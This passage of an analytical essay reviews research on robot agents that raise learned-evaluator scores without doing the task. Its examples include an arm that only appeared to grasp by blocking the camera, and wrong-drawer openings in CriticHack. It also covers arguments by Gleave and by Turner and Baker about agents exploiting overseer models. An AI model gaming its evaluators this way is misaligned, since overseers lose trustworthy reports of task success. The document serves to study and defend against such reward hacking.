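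A planner may also lack the attackers' tools. Most of the attackers in earlier sections had the model's gradients, a renderer and as much time for offline search as they wanted. A robot usually gets a single number after each attempt, and it may be unable to print a pattern. If it searches with its own model of the world, that model replaces the renderer, and its inaccuracies will make some tricks fail. Huang and colleagues' objects lost up to 28 points of success when only the renderer changed.

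Lacking gradients matters most in a search for patterns with thousands of colour values. A viewpoint takes only a few numbers to describe, so Dong and colleagues could find viewpoints from which a classifier made mistakes using only its outputs. A robot's choice of where to put its hand relative to the camera also takes only a few numbers to describe.

### Agents that raised the score without doing the task

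Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents in simulation without a hand-written score. They used reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent through trial and error. People repeatedly picked the better of two short clips of the agent's behaviour. A network learned a score that fit their choices, and the agent trained on that score. People judged less than 1% of what the agent did.

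One of these agents was supposed to grasp objects. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), it put its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by drawing thick white lines in the scene, which helped people judge depth. The network had learned the error from the people watching, who saw the scene from a viewpoint that hid the gap between hand and object. The error depended on that viewpoint, and a second camera at the side would have shown the gap.

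Researchers now often use vision-language models to judge from video whether a robot completed its task. These models make plain mistakes even when no agent is trying to exploit them. *RoboReward* (2026) describes two by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robots. It gave full marks to a robot that was still holding a toy monkey above the towel where it was meant to put the toy, and two out of five to one that had opened a drawer as asked. The second mistake makes it easier for a trick to outscore real success. *VLAW* (2026) found that a smaller model was too optimistic when asked for a yes or no, and accepted a "yes" only if the model gave that word a probability above 0.8. This substantially reduced the number of false successes on 40 hand-labelled recordings.

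In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg, with a vision-language model as the only source of reward. The model often reported success before the arm had finished. Over five training runs, the agent collected more and more reward but never completed the task.

They then had a second model rewrite the evaluator's instructions, using a few recordings of the task done properly. They cut these recordings off at successive moments to get examples of unfinished work. When the task was to pick up a can, the evaluator reported success in 26.1% of unfinished clips with the original instructions and in none with the rewritten ones. However, it recognised only 68.8% of the finished clips, down from all of them. These figures overstate the improvement because they come from the same clips that guided the rewriting.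 But agents trained with the new instructions also did better, including a real arm that learned to put a lid on a pot. After about 100 attempts, its success rate was 20% higher than with the original instructions, and about as high as with a hand-made success test.

The real arm's result matters for the argument about physical action because the false successes came from a real camera filming a real pot. Since the recordings contain only honest attempts, the rewriting can teach an evaluator that a half-finished job isn't finished, but it can't prepare the evaluator for a trick that no demonstrator tried.

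### Opening the wrong drawer

*CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is the most careful test. A simulated robot had to open the middle drawer of several, and the simulator recorded which drawer actually moved. The researchers trained copies of the same starting policy on different scores, including one from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether a robot succeeded, and one directly from the simulator.

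Training on the simulator's record raised success by 13.9 percentage points and left wrong-drawer openings almost unchanged. Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 points but also raised wrong-drawer openings by 10.9 points, which a developer who watched only the success rate would have missed. The usual check of the evaluator did not reveal the problem either, because Robometer scored a random success above a random failure about 85% of the time. When the failure was a wrong-drawer opening, the figure was only 54%, hardly better than guessing.

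Training with a penalty on departures from the starting behaviour multiplies the probability of each course of events by e^(*r*/β), where *r* is its score and β sets the strength of the penalty, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If β is large, a type of outcome becomes more common whenever its average score is above the average of the other outcomes, even if it scores lower than success.

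As a rough check of how well this fits, the fourth column below gives every attempt its group's average score and sets 1/β to 2, a value chosen to match the amount of change.

| Outcome | Average Robometer score | Share before training | Share by the formula | Share after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle drawer opened | 0.64 | 17.2% | 29.7% | 27.4% |
| Wrong drawer opened | 0.61 | 14.1% | 22.9% | 25.0% |
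| Any other failure | 0.18 | 68.7% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

Most of the starting policy's failures achieved nothing and scored low, and training replaced them with openings of both the right drawer and the wrong one. When Luo and colleagues optimised harder in one set of runs, wrong-drawer openings became dominant and the success rate fell.

They also made predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to stack a red cube next to a decoy, and the starting policy chose a cube by its position. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions, whichever cube was involved, so they predicted that training would increase wrong stacks only when the decoy was in that position. Wrong stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. All nine such predictions held, including seven made in advance.

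The trained policies then ran on a real arm, with 120 trials for each kind of training. They opened the wrong drawer in 24.2% of trials after training on Robometer, up from 8.3% before, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's record. The gap is very uncertain and could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 25 points. Because the policies had learned in simulation, this test measured whether the error carries over to a real robot, not whether training on a real robot would have produced it.

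When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to name the upper drawer, Robometer still gave higher scores to the attempts that opened the middle one. Its scores reflected the type of task but not which drawer the instruction meant. Physical constraints gave no protection because this error did not depend on viewpoint or light. An open drawer looks open from any side. A planner that averages scores selects for persistent errors of this kind.

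Luo and colleagues also found a repair. After each attempt, the simulator returned every object that the instruction didn't name to its starting place and redrew the scene, and Robometer scored the new picture. Wrong-drawer openings then rose no more than they did under training on the true record, and success rose by 14.1 points. The repair needs a simulator and designers who have already thought of this type of failure. The same is true of their check before training, in which someone has to sort the failures into the right groups.

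The agents in these studies exploited broad mistakes by the evaluator, such as taking an unfinished job for a finished one, and none made anything like a printed patch. It is also unclear whether they discovered the trick. The drawer policy already opened the wrong drawer in one attempt in seven, and training made that accident more common. An agent that had to find a trick it had never stumbled on would face a much harder search, which these experiments hardly tested.

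### Two published warnings

Adam Gleave, of the research non-profit FAR.AI, argues in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that many plans for controlling advanced AI depend on a helper model that trains or checks the main one. If the helper is vulnerable to attack and its score trains the main system, training rewards the main system for exploiting the helper. This can happen without any intent in the main system, because the "adversary" can be a simple training procedure that follows whatever raises the score.

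Gleave rates risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. He rates training on a learned evaluator as high risk, with medium ability and high incentive. He rates imitating human demonstrations as low to medium risk, because the system gains nothing by fooling anyone. He gives the same rating to a tool that only inspects the finished system, though the risk grows if developers keep adjusting the system until it passes. He calls these ratings subjective, as well as his estimate of a 20% chance that anyone solves the underlying weakness before AI transforms the world.

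Gleave's main evidence that improving evaluators won't by itself fix the problem comes from Go. His group trained an opponent for KataGo, a program that plays far better than any human, using less than 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of KataGo in 97% of games. A later one won 76% of games even when KataGo searched 10 million positions. Go involves no camera, and a player can place each stone exactly, so these results resemble digital attacks more than physical ones. Gleave mentions physical attacks only briefly, as proof that people can exploit such flaws in the real world, and doesn't discuss how much having to act through a camera would limit the main system.

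Turner and Baker make a different claim in *Don't Design Agents Which Exploit Adversarial Inputs* (2022). It concerns the goals of a finished agent, and they explicitly set aside the use of a score during training. In their parable, one child wants to work hard and another wants his mother to judge that he works hard. At first the two behave alike. But the mother's crush on the gym teacher distorts her judgement, so the second child starts spending his time near the gym. As he gets cleverer, he finds larger flaws in her judgement, while the first child has no reason to look for any.

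Turner and Baker argue that an agent that cares only about an evaluator's score and searches a large number of plans will find the evaluator's worst mistakes. They expect this even for simple goals such as making diamonds, so they recommend avoiding such agents rather than trying to perfect the evaluator. The evaluator in their argument may be a calculation inside the agent that rates imagined plans without using sensors. If so, a camera protects against this search only to the extent that the agent correctly predicts what the camera would record.

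### Replies, and where they leave the planner

Several readers doubted that capable agents search in this way. One compared human planning to an image generator that starts with a model of plausible pictures and uses a classifier to adjust the result. This reader argued that people start from plausible plans and favour those that seem likely to work, and that choosing the highest-scoring plan regardless of plausibility would give nonsense. Another reader replied that sampling plans this way is equivalent to maximising the score minus a penalty for straying from the plausible ones.

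That penalty also appears in the formula for the drawer experiment, so the experiment has some bearing on this exchange. The penalty discourages plans that the starting policy would almost never produce, which probably include most strange patterns. It didn't prevent the wrong-drawer openings, which were plausible from the start. Starting from plausible behaviour therefore protects much better against strange tricks than against ordinary mistakes that the evaluator scores highly.

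Another reader suggested using many different evaluators and choosing plans on which they agree, much as a car might compare its camera with LiDAR. Turner answered that the agent would still be trying to trick each evaluator, and that a better design would avoid this conflict. One commenter added that nobody has clearly shown a workable alternative to this kind of search for very capable systems.

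*Do the Safety Properties of Powerful AI Systems Need to Be Adversarially Robust?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, began with the question of where an attack would come from if nobody is trying to fool the system. One participant answered that it would come from the agent's own planning, which searches for whatever its value function (its internal evaluator) rates highest. Another objected that a trained agent uses what it has learned to get what it wants, rather than treating its value function as a target.

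Two participants argued about an imaginary agent that has learned to value diamonds but can't tell them from "Liemonds", fakes that are much easier to mass-produce. The objector thought the agent would study geology or visit jewellers, because such plans had brought it diamonds before. In the objector's view, it had never had a reason to look for loopholes in its own idea of a diamond. The other participant replied that a new environment offers loopholes that training never contained, and that an intelligent agent will think of them. For example, a person who values saving lives might decide to freeze people's heads so that someone could later upload them to a computer, even though nothing in that person's upbringing encouraged it.

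The two did agree that an agent is optimising its value function if it predicts the outcomes of its actions and always takes the action that function rates highest. They disagreed about whether capable agents will work this way, and no experiment discussed here addresses that question.

| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| Image-based evaluators mistake some failures for successes | measured on several models |
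| Training on such an evaluator makes those failures more common | measured in simulation, and the habit carried over to one real arm |
| An agent needs no gradients from the evaluator for this | measured, for mistakes the agent already made by chance |
| An agent will invent new physical tricks, such as patterns | argued from what human attackers achieved |
| A capable agent will plan to raise the score itself | argued, and disputed |
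| Acting through a camera removes most usable errors | argued from attacks that ignored viewpoint |

### An experiment that could decide

An experiment could place a robot arm at a table with a box, some blocks and a set of coloured tiles. The arm's task would be to put a block in the box, and a fixed evaluator would judge success from a camera image. Sensors under the box would record what actually happened, but the agent would never see their readings. The experimenters would make the task easy for some agents and very hard for others, because fooling the evaluator should help an agent most when it rarely succeeds at the task.

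Before any training, people with the evaluator's weights would use EOT to look for a tile arrangement that the evaluator scores as a success from most angles. If they found none, the test would need another evaluator, because an agent's failure to find such an arrangement means little if none might exist. Agents would then train on the evaluator's score alone, some with a fixed camera and others with a camera and lamp that move before each attempt. The test would also need agents trained on the hidden sensors and the evaluator's scores for random tile arrangements as controls.

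If agents learned to arrange the tiles under the fixed camera but never under the moving one, having to survive changes of view would be a real barrier to an agent's search, even though people can get past it. If they learned it under both, the barrier would be weak. If they learned it under neither, although people had found an arrangement that works, the protection would come from the agents' limited search, and the experimenters should repeat the test with more attempts to see how long it lasts.

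A final round would test the disagreement about diamonds. The experimenters would put a new object on the table, such as a photograph of a block in a box that the evaluator accepts as a real one. Some trained agents would act as they had learned to, and others would use a model of the world to search for the plan with the highest predicted score. If only the searching agents held up the photograph, Turner and Baker's warning would apply to how an agent chooses its actions, and training on a score wouldn't be enough to make an agent do this. If the searching agents also ignored the photograph, even though their models correctly predicted its effect, something other than the score would be determining their actions, as the objector on LessWrong expected.
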